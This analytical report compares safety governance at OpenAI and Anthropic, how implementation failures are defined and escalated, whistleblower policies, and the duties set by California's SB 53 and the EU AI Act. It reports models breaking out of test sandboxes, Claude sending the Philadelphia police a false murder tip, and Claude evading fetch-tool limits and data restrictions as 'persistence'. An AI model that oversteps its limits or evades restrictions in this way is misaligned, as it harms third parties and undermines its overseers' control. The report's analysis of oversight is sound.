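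For most of the first year after the restructuring, Kolter was the only director who sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. OpenAI had promised both states that it would add a second such director within a year. Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreement in September 2026 and listed this promise as not yet met. It noted that two new directors appointed in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards.

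Christiano filled the gap in September. He had led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and served as one of Anthropic's first trustees. He sits on the Foundation's board and the SSC, and Stokel-Walker reports that he attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. His appointment meets Delaware's condition. California's version requires a "current" nonprofit director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which might mean someone who was already on the board in 2025, but that reading would be too literal.

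Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. Two months later, he said AI companies should stop working on better algorithms "right now", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

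A new director who says this in public has evidently not become a spokesman for the company. But with only one seat, Christiano cannot stop that work himself and has to persuade his colleagues on the committee and the Foundation's board.

### How the two compare

| Test | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's Foundation and SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Risk Reports, staff criticism of them and regular briefings | The SSC chair attends the company's board meetings and receives its papers |
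| Power to stop a release | Direct if the case relies heavily on rivals' models, otherwise through directors | Direct, even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards |
| Independence | No financial stake, but the company's board chose the first trustees | Kolter and Christiano sit only on the nonprofit's board, most other directors on both |
| Use | Has elected directors, with no publicly known case of stopping a release | Formally requested two delays by May 2026 |

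The trustees and the SSC both depend on managers for most of what they know, although Anthropic's trustees also see the internal criticism of a Risk Report and can now ask for an outside review. At OpenAI, Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and hear what the directors hear, but that does not help if nobody tells the directors either. Nobody told OpenAI's earlier board about the unapproved GPT-4 test, so an observer at its meetings would not have learned about it.

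Not For Private Gain adds that the SSC consists of part-time directors and has no publicly known staff of its own. It cites testimony in which Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The memorandum partly remedies this by requiring the company to provide the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles disagreements. But borrowed employees would later return to the company and may not want to embarrass their managers. The committee would do better to hire a few specialists itself, as would Anthropic's trustees, who have other demanding jobs or interests.

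OpenAI's SSC has the stronger power over releases. It can stop a release because its members think the model is dangerous, without first showing that the company relied on a particular kind of argument. The incidents of summer 2026 happened during testing, so neither body's power over releases would necessarily have prevented them. The SSC's authority also covers development, so it could presumably have required better isolation if it had known about the weakness. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about OpenAI's earlier failures to contain its models. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

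Independence is harder to compare. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the choice of Anthropic's trustees a gamble on their character. He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The best reply to that doubt is that the trustees have since chosen their own successors, and only Shah remains of the original five. But agreeable trustees will tend to elect agreeable successors. Cuéllar's move to a senior job at Anthropic raises a more practical worry. There is no reason to think he did anything wrong, but trustees who might want such a job have a reason to stay on good terms with management. Barring trustees from such jobs for a few years after they leave the trust would be a simple remedy.

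The main objection to OpenAI's arrangement is that most directors serve two organisations whose interests can differ. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain notes that Vélez and Vince also run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. The reply is that directors must ignore profits when deciding on safety, and that those on both boards receive annual training on their separate duties. Shared directors also know the business better than outsiders would.

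The rule about ignoring profits is a good one, but it applies only once directors recognise a decision as a safety decision. A launch date is a commercial matter, but it also determines how much time the testers have. Directors who would rather not delay a product may sincerely see only the commercial side, so it is important that Kolter and Christiano, who have no seat on the company's board, can raise the safety side.

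The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company. It owns about 26%, a stake that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion, and plans to fund its charitable work from this wealth. Its directors could justify a faster launch on the grounds that it would pay for more medical research. Anthropic's trust does not face this temptation, so it is more independent, at least financially.

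OpenAI has the stronger evidence that its oversight body uses its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the SSC had twice formally requested delays to models. He said its requests for more information before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. He has an interest in presenting his committee as effective, but he was under oath, and OpenAI's staff could have contradicted him. The testimony also suggests that the committee usually reviews a model before its release, when a review is most useful.

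Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Two short delays for missing paperwork would mean much less than two delays over a dangerous capability. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked them to give up much. There is even less evidence about the trust. Anthropic's managers may have anticipated its objections, or the trustees may have had none. OpenAI and Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing a short annual list of the changes each body requested and what happened next.

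### Developers with no such body

The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published in 2025 did not give a trust or nonprofit comparable power over directors or releases. Google DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Meta funds an Oversight Board through an independent trust, but the board rules on posts and accounts on Meta's social networks, not on whether an AI model is safe to release.

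These companies answer to their boards and, through them, to shareholders. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the board, so a director who wanted to halt a model would have to persuade him. A large company with many other businesses can more easily afford to delay one model than a company that sells little else. This might make its managers more patient, but it doesn't give anyone outside the ordinary chain of command the right to require a delay.

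## How implementation failures are defined and escalated

A board, trust or safety committee can act only on problems that reach it, and whether a problem does depends partly on how staff interpret it. An engineer who sees a late test as a scheduling matter will mention it to a manager, while one who sees it as a broken promise might escalate it. Escalating a problem means passing it to someone with more authority or independence, outside the regular reporting cycle if necessary.

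An implementation failure occurs when a developer does not carry out a promised safety measure, carries it out late, or carries it out in a form that does not work as described. This counts as a failure even if it causes no harm and the developer had no bad intent.

### Failures, incidents, deviations and missed goals

An incident is an event that caused harm or came close to it. Failures and incidents often occur together, but either can occur alone. After the break-ins of summer 2026, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for weaknesses in its sandboxes. It found configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had compromised systems outside the sandbox. These were failures, since Anthropic relied on the sandboxes for containment, but no outsider was harmed. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, by contrast, models acted against real people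 even though the network worked as its designers intended.

A deviation is a difference between a developer's practices and the ones it last described. Not every deviation is a failure, since some are improvements, such as replacing a filter with a better one. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in a Risk Report or to track noteworthy departures and disclose them, generally in the next report. A safeguard can therefore stop working for two months without breaching the policy, as long as Anthropic tracks the lapse and discloses it afterwards. Anthropic also promises to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk, but it makes no such promise about temporary ones.

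Anthropic does not treat the goals on its Frontier Safety Roadmap as hard commitments, but it has promised to mention any missed goal in its next Risk Report. It also promises to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because it cannot achieve it.

| Term | Test | What version 3.4 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation failure | Did the company omit or delay a promised measure, or did the measure not work as described? | Early notice to the board only if a staff report proves true and involves a material safety risk |
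| Incident | Did harm occur, or nearly occur? | No separate procedure |
| Deviation | Does practice differ from the last Risk Report? | Disclosure of noteworthy cases, generally in the next Risk Report |
| Missed goal | Did the company miss a target on its roadmap? | Disclosure in the next Risk Report |

One event can fit several rows. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations, which was an implementation failure from its first day in May 2025. It became a disclosed deviation in August 2026, when the company described it in a Risk Report. It would also have been an incident if a contractor had used the gap to get dangerous help.

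Noncompliance is narrower than failure, because it means the company broke the framework itself. Clear examples would be releasing a model on a marginal-risk argument without the votes of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, or knowingly putting something misleading in a Risk Report. An employee may correctly identify a failed safeguard even though no one broke the policy. Anthropic's internal reporting system deals with noncompliance.

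### The lapses of October 2024

Anthropic disclosed four shortcomings from the policy's first year. They are a useful test of these definitions because none caused any known harm and the company explained each one.

The late evaluations are the easiest to classify. Version 1.0 required tests every three months, and staff finished one round three days late. That is an implementation failure, though a very small one. Anthropic said the extra days let its teams get more out of the model, which made the tests better. This is plausible, and most people would accept a short delay for a better test. But a team under pressure can give the same explanation for a delay of three weeks. Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by clarifying how to measure the interval and extending it to six months.

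In the second case, some tests omitted basic elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting a model to perform as well as it can. These include best-of-N, in which testers let the model answer several times and keep the best answer, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask it to reason step by step. Without them, testers may conclude that a model cannot do something that a patient criminal could get it to do. A promised measure had not fully worked as described, and this was potentially the most serious of the four cases because every decision about safeguards depended on the test results.

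Anthropic judged that it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model. It had recorded the omissions in its internal Capability Report, so the report's approvers could take them into account, and it began to track such gaps systematically. The judgment may well have been correct, but the best evidence for it would have been a second round of tests with the missing techniques, and the published explanation mentions none.

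To maintain a safety buffer, Anthropic had promised tests that would give a warning while a model still needed a sixfold increase in effective compute to reach the level of concern. In one area of risk, it had not explicitly designed the tests to establish that distance. It relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques could not produce confident predictions.

The size of the buffer mattered because models could grow fourfold between tests. If the tests really gave only a threefold buffer, a model that narrowly avoided triggering them could end up a third beyond the level of concern before it was tested again. Anthropic considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly.

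The board and the trust had a promise of a sixfold buffer but not the buffer itself. Calling this a failure of implementation seems harsh, since probably nobody could have kept the promise. But directors need to hear about an impossible promise at least as much as a neglected one, because more effort will not fix an impossible one.

In the last case, staff replaced version 1.0's sample tasks for measuring autonomy, which were listed as placeholders, with tests they considered better. On one reading of the policy, they also had to update its text, a step that would have gone to the board, but nobody did. Anthropic called the requirement ambiguous. Whether staff failed to implement the policy depends on which reading is correct, so a definition of failure can't settle such a case until the requirement is clarified.

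Anthropic responded to the missing techniques mainly by changing what staff did. In the other three cases, it largely changed the policy instead, which can also end a breach. The changes were reasonable, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses without any publicly known outside pressure. It did not say whether the officer's quarterly reports had already listed them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board learned of them at the time or only after the annual review.

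Version 1.0 required early notice of "substantial" failures, and Anthropic evidently did not consider these substantial. A workable criterion would be whether the failure could have changed a decision to train or release a model, or left a serious danger without protection. The three days clearly do not meet that criterion. The missing techniques come much closer, since better evaluation might have shown that the model was nearer to a threshold.

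### The route for a noncompliance report

Under version 3.4, staff who suspect noncompliance can report it, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive outside the officer's reporting line. Anthropic must then investigate promptly, take "appropriate and proportional" corrective action if the report turns out to be true, and document the report and the investigation's findings.

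The board's quarterly update covers even the reports that the company could not substantiate. This is sensible because one unproved complaint about a team may mean nothing, but five in a year would give a careful director reason to ask questions. When a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic promptly notifies the board and may also notify the public.

These rules are good but leave a lot to the judgment of whoever receives the report. Anthropic sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, and it has to notify the board promptly only once it has decided that the report is true, so a slow investigation delays the warning. The rules also do not name an investigator or require anyone to tell the employee what happened.

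Under version 1.0, the officer reported deficiencies to both the board and the trust, but version 3.4 mentions only reporting noncompliance to the board. The trustees get regular briefings on Risk Reports, which cover safeguards, and the directors they elected could presumably tell them the rest. Sending the trustees the same quarterly update as the board would be simpler.

### From the December 2025 text to the February 2026 text

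The detailed procedure is in a separate noncompliance and anti-retaliation policy, which Anthropic published in December 2025. AIWI, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers at AI companies, assesses the policy in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). In the version it describes, anonymous reports went to the officer, Jared Kaplan, through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting platform. Reports about Kaplan's own behaviour went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

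Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, but AIWI thought it also seemed to cover research partners and organisations that evaluate models. This could be valuable because a tester at a contractor may be the first to notice that a supposedly isolated machine is online. The tester also has less to lose at Anthropic than an employee does, though a contract might be at risk.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy to fit version 3.0 of the RSP, and published the revision in March. According to Anthropic, the new text expanded the reporting channels and added a way for employees to make informal inquiries about potential violations. Informal inquiries are useful because most people who notice something odd are not sure that it breaks a rule, and accusing colleagues of noncompliance on a suspicion is a large step. If this option had existed in 2024, an employee could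 have asked whether replacing the placeholder tests required a policy update.

A drawback of inquiries is that the board may never learn of them. The quarterly updates cover reports of potential noncompliance, and it is not obvious that an employee who asks whether a lapse matters, and is told it does not, has made a report. Anthropic could fix this by giving directors a short quarterly list of the questions and answers, without names, which would also show them how the officer has been interpreting the policy.

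The largest improvement on paper is in who receives complaints about the officer. The December procedure sent them to the president, while Version 3.4 requires at least one recipient to be a board member. But Daniela Amodei is both president and a board member, so Anthropic could satisfy the new rule without changing the recipient. A director elected by the trust would be a better choice, because these directors don't manage the company or owe their seats to the people who do.

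The policy has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive, which is surprising because Dario Amodei approves Risk Reports jointly with the officer. An employee who thinks Amodei has broken the policy can report this to Kaplan, who approved the same decisions, or to another executive, who probably works for Amodei and, in the president's case, is his sister. She may well treat the complaint fairly, but the employee has to trust that she will before making it. Nothing prevents an employee from writing directly to an outside director, but a frightened employee would need to see that option in the policy.

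### The same lapse in a minor and a material form

Suppose Anthropic's latest Risk Report describes a weekly check in which security staff read every alert from the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. One week the person responsible is ill, and the check happens four days late. The alerts turn out to be harmless, but an engineer on another team notices the delay and wonders whether it is a violation.

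She makes an informal inquiry. The officer's staff reply that the check was late, that this is a temporary deviation, and that a second person will cover future absences. The next Risk Report probably does not mention the delay, because it was trivial. If she files a formal report instead, the officer investigates, corrects the problem in the same way, documents it, and mentions it briefly in the quarterly board update. Both responses are proportionate to the lapse, whereas calling an emergency board meeting over a four-day delay would lead people to ignore the next such meeting.

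Now suppose the check stops for seven weeks because the officer has moved the staff responsible for it to a product launch. The officer knows the check has stopped but approves a new Risk Report that still describes it as weekly. Several of the unread alerts are about an agent that copied passwords it did not need. The engineer finds out on 2 March.

She reports it anonymously. Because the report concerns the officer's conduct, it must go to at least one board member from the start. The company investigates and confirms the report by 30 March. Seven weeks of unread alerts about agents with stolen passwords are surely a material safety risk, so Anthropic must promptly notify the whole board. It must also take corrective action, which here would mean resuming the check and deciding what to do about the officer. It may tell the public, and it should correct the Risk Report, since readers have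 relied on a false description.

The rules work reasonably well in this case, but between 2 and 30 March the policy does not require the director who received the report to tell the other directors, or the officer to step aside from approving releases. A company might do both anyway, but it would be better to decide this before a well-liked person is accused.

Anonymity would also give the engineer only limited protection. NAVEX can hide her name, but perhaps six people had access to the unread alerts and the officer knows who they are, so the contents of her report could identify her. She would then have to rely on the promise that nobody will punish her.

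### Protection for people who report

In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to protect people who report noncompliance from retaliation. That version doesn't describe a penalty for a manager who retaliates or a separate person to hear complaints about retaliation, though Anthropic's fuller policy on the subject may cover both.

Whistleblowers in other industries have faced retaliation after reporting internally. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, which rewards people for reporting fraud. In 75% of successful cases in 2021, the whistleblower had first raised the concern internally. The same was true in 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. The National Whistleblower Center, a US nonprofit, therefore urges great caution about using a company's own channel.

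The second figure does not show that most people who report internally suffer for it. An employer can hardly retaliate against someone it does not know has complained, so people who go straight to a regulator in confidence will be rare among the victims of retaliation. Still, an engineer deciding whether to speak to the officer is right to ask how Anthropic treated the last person who did.

Nobody outside the company can answer that question. AIWI would like Anthropic to publish how many reports it receives, what share are anonymous, how often reporters experience retaliation and whether they are satisfied with the outcome. A high share of anonymous reports might mean that staff do not trust the process enough to give their names. Publishing these few numbers each year would take little effort. In the December text, Anthropic committed to monitoring the system and to internal and external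 reviews of compliance with it, which AIWI called a first among frontier developers. Anthropic has also informally given METR some information about how much staff use the system.

Employees need protection after they leave, too. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise a company, which employers often obtain in exchange for severance pay. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign such clauses by threatening their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, and that the agreements also barred them from mentioning the clause. OpenAI dropped the practice and released most former employees from it. In July 2024, Sam McCandlish, then Anthropic's responsible officer, acknowledged that some Anthropic severance agreements had also contained such clauses. He said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people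 who raised safety concerns.

Version 3.4 turns this into a standing commitment. Anthropic will not impose non-disparagement obligations on employees, candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. If it offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause will not prohibit the signer from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. The secrecy was arguably the worst part of OpenAI's old agreements, because outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or was barred from voicing them.

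The commitment restricts how Anthropic can respond to criticism, but former employees still owe the company confidentiality. They can say that its containment is careless but may not be free to publish the document that proves it. The commitment also does not cover contractors, although tens of thousands of them have worked with Anthropic's models.

### Channels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, more than a year before Anthropic did. AIWI attributes this to the scandals of that year and credits Anthropic with publishing without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. The credit is fair, but Anthropic was under some pressure, because AIWI had been campaigning publicly for such policies since July 2025, with more than 35 signatories.

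OpenAI's policy covers concerns about the company generally, including violations of the law, and offers an anonymous hotline. Anthropic published only the part of its policy that deals with the RSP and leaves other misconduct to policies that were not public in December 2025. An Anthropic employee who discovers a problem therefore has to decide which kind it is before choosing a channel, and a failed safeguard could easily breach both the RSP and the law. AIWI also found the relationship between Anthropic's policies confusing.

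An advantage of Anthropic's narrower channel, though, is that it leads to people who know the safety framework and has rules on what the board must be told and when. A general hotline also handles expense fraud and harassment, and the person who answers may not recognise that a weak capability test is serious. OpenAI partly addresses this in its April 2025 safety framework, which directs concerns about the framework to the general policy. The framework also commits the company to investigate potential noncompliance that it identifies in any other way, so an investigation does not have to wait for an employee to complain.

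When AIWI compared the companies in December 2025, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the French developer Mistral had published no such policy, or only fragments of one. Google forbids retaliation against employees who report misconduct in good faith in its public code of conduct, and a company of that size certainly has internal reporting channels, which may be better than Anthropic's. But a researcher thinking of joining Google DeepMind cannot look up who would receive a report that one of its review councils had ignored a failed safeguard, and outsiders cannot suggest improvements to rules they have not seen.

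### Failures that no employee reports

Version 1.0 called for early notice to the board when an implementation failure occurred, while version 3.4 calls for it when staff report one. Both versions cover a serious problem that an employee reports, but only version 1.0 calls for early notice if the failure is discovered another way.

| How the failure comes to light | Early notice under version 1.0 | Early notice under version 3.4 |
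|---|---|---|
| An employee reports it | If substantial | If substantiated and a material safety risk |
| The officer discovers it | If substantial | No express duty |
| A contractor, rival or outside evaluator reveals it | If substantial | No express duty, unless it counts as a staff report |
| An employee reports it, but it does not breach the policy | If substantial | Probably none |
| Nobody discovers it | None | None |

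The third row describes how Anthropic learned of its most serious problem in 2026. A disclosure by OpenAI prompted the search that found the July break-ins, and as far as outsiders know, no employee had filed a report about them. Anthropic has channels for outsiders, including a form for reporting security vulnerabilities, bug bounty programmes and an address where users can report safety problems. These are sensible, but the RSP does not connect them to the board. Anthropic's directors probably heard about the break-ins from an executive rather than from the newspapers, but that executive would have chosen to tell them. Reporting rules are supposed to remove that kind of choice.

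The fourth row follows from how Anthropic treats deviations. Suppose an employee reports in March that a filter has been off since January. The investigator confirms it but finds that the policy allows temporary deviations as long as the company later discloses the noteworthy ones. The report of noncompliance is therefore unsubstantiated, even though every fact in it was correct. The board sees it in the quarterly update, which is some protection, but nobody has to tell the directors in March. A sensible investigator would tell them then anyway if the filter guarded against a serious danger.

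Small failures can also add up to a large one. A late test, an unread alert and an outdated list of who can access the weights might each be immaterial but together show that a team has fallen behind on its commitments. Version 1.0 handled this better than version 3.4 because it required the officer to list deficiencies every quarter, even if no one had complained.

However, version 1.0 relied on the officer to report failures, including the officer's own. Version 3.4 lets staff bypass the officer and sends the board even the complaints that come to nothing, which helps an employee who suspects that the officer is hiding a problem. The old rule suited cases where an honest officer knew about the problem. Anthropic could keep both advantages by adding a sentence that requires prompt notice of any material failure, whoever finds it. This would not flood directors with trivia, because it would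 cover only material failures.

A sentence like that would not help with the situation in the last row of the table, and a minor episode in Philadelphia shows how long a company can remain in that situation.

### The Philadelphia tip

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model's task was to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, one of which described the murder and had a form for tips. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the website had not given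 a description.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, notified the police on 7 October and published an account two days later. The police had not known about the tip. They searched their records and found that it had gone to spam and never reached an investigator, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story. They called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

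The delay was closer to three months. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and nine more to tell the police, so almost 90% of the delay came before anyone at the company could have escalated it. Nine days is still rather long to take to tell the police that a tip is fictional. But even if Anthropic had called within an hour of discovering it on 28 September, the police would already have had the tip for ten weeks. If the form's spam filter had let it through, a detective might have spent part of that time looking for a nonexistent witness.

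This was an incident, or at least a near miss, but the implementation failure is surprisingly hard to find. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by ABC News, the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, so the model arguably broke no explicit rule, and the people who ran the test had apparently set it up as they intended. An employee who checked the safeguards against a list could have found them all in place. The late evaluations of 2024 were nearly the opposite case, an implementation failure with no incident.

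A staff report would also have been an unlikely remedy, because an employee would have had to read that transcript among a vast number of others and recognise what had happened. The police could not have used Anthropic's channels for outsiders either, because they could not tell from the form that an AI model had filled it in.

Anthropic's widened search for break-ins that summer covered many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first stage looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. A search for break-ins could meet its goal and still miss a much less severe problem, such as a false tip, so the choice of what to search for limits which problems can reach the board.

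The detector Anthropic built over the summer might not have helped either, because it checked for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, and Haiku was supposed to be online.

The tip was one of several cases the company disclosed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. It also got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its webpage-fetching tool. Some cases involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

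According to Fortune, Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. In another case on a government website, the model submitted forms when it should have stopped just before submitting them. The Philadelphia tip fits the description less well, because the model does not seem to have met any obstacle. More careful training against persistence might therefore not prevent this kind of mistake, but an instruction not to submit forms probably would have.

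Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the break-ins. That is reasonable if severity means damage done. For escalation, the time to discovery also matters, because the company found the false tip through the same kind of after-the-fact search it would have needed to find something worse.

The company's response was stricter than its assessment might suggest. Bot Mutiny reports that it switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, asks whether the company's new means of blocking such actions will work. The company was right to require proof that its monitoring works before restoring access, because teams that want access back now have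 a reason to improve detection.

Anthropic also published the account much sooner than its policy required. The previous Risk Report came out in August, so the next could have come as late as February 2027. The October account, published 11 days after the company found the tip, belongs to a newer series of separate reports on model behaviour, which Anthropic wants to publish more often. But Anthropic started this series by choice and could choose to stop it, and the RSP itself did not require anyone to inform the police.

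For each serious case, a company could record when the problem began, when someone discovered it, when the board heard and when the people affected heard. Security teams in other industries routinely measure the time between the first two dates, known as the time to detection. In the Philadelphia case, a director who saw all four dates would have noticed that the reporting channels contributed very little to the delay, and would have asked about the monitoring instead.

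## Duties and deadlines set by law

Anthropic decided for itself when to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip. Laws in California, the European Union and New York set deadlines for reporting much more serious incidents. They also make some of developers' voluntary promises legal duties, including those about who is responsible and what directors are told. These laws would have done little to help in Philadelphia, because the tip injured nobody and the deadlines start only after a company discovers the problem.

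### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies must write and publish a safety framework, "implement" it and "comply with" it, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

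The framework has to cover ten matters, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights, and reviews before a company releases a model or uses it extensively itself. Another is the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out the rest. The law does not require a responsible officer, a report to the board or a veto, but a company that describes such a practice in its framework has to follow it. A developer that writes that a named officer reports to the board every quarter therefore commits a violation if a report is skipped, while a commitment only to oversight by senior leaders would be hard to violate.

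A developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance or its management of catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

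Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

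A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

These definitions are narrow, since only the fourth covers an event that has not yet harmed anyone. If someone stole the weights of even the most capable model, the developer would not have to report it under the first definition until somebody was hurt. The law probably did not cover the break-ins of summer 2026 either, because they caused no known injuries.

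The law also requires a large developer to send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets in writing. They are confidential and exempt from public records requests. They give the state some warning about unreleased models, though the developer writes both the assessment and the summary.

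Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers to the public or violations of the law, which include departures from the published framework. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company may withhold it from that person, but the text does not require it to.

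Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires no such monthly update, but the statutory channel is open only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices that a filter is off may not qualify, and a contractor's staff probably don't. If an employee who does qualify shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

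A large developer that breaks its own framework, misses an incident report or misleads the public can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

### Who is responsible under the EU code

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. It adds further duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

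That chapter is much more specific than SB 53 about who does what. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, sets out four responsibilities and an arrangement that normally satisfies the code:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
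| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management, checking it and conducting assessments | An executive with no responsibility for research, products or similar core business |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

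This arrangement is close to the internal auditors' three lines, with the board above them, and it separates roles that Anthropic's officer combines. Jared Kaplan, as chief science officer, could own the risks but could not be the executive who monitors how the company manages them. Anthropic might have given the monitoring to someone else without publicising it, and a signatory can justify a different arrangement. But the post described in Anthropic's policy is not the simplest way to comply.

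The code also brings back something like the list of deficiencies from Anthropic's version 1.0. At least every 12 months after releasing a model, a signatory must assess its own adherence to its framework, including every instance of non-adherence and the reasons for it. If the assessment suggests that more lapses are likely, the signatory must plan how to prevent them. The duty to notify regulators covers the framework and its updates but does not expressly include this assessment, and directors would be wise to ask for a copy.

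For serious incidents, the code sets a different reporting deadline for each type of harm, counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company must report even if it only suspects a causal link, as long as the link is reasonably likely. The first report must give the incident's start and end dates, as far as the company knows them, so that a regulator can see how long it went unnoticed. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

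### What the AI Office can do

The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also have a model taken off the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €300 million, compared with $1 million in California. A company can also be fined just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

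A separate EU law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, until December 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the proposed delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies whose models pose systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool that, unlike California's internal channel, lets people who work with AI developers report violations without going through the company.

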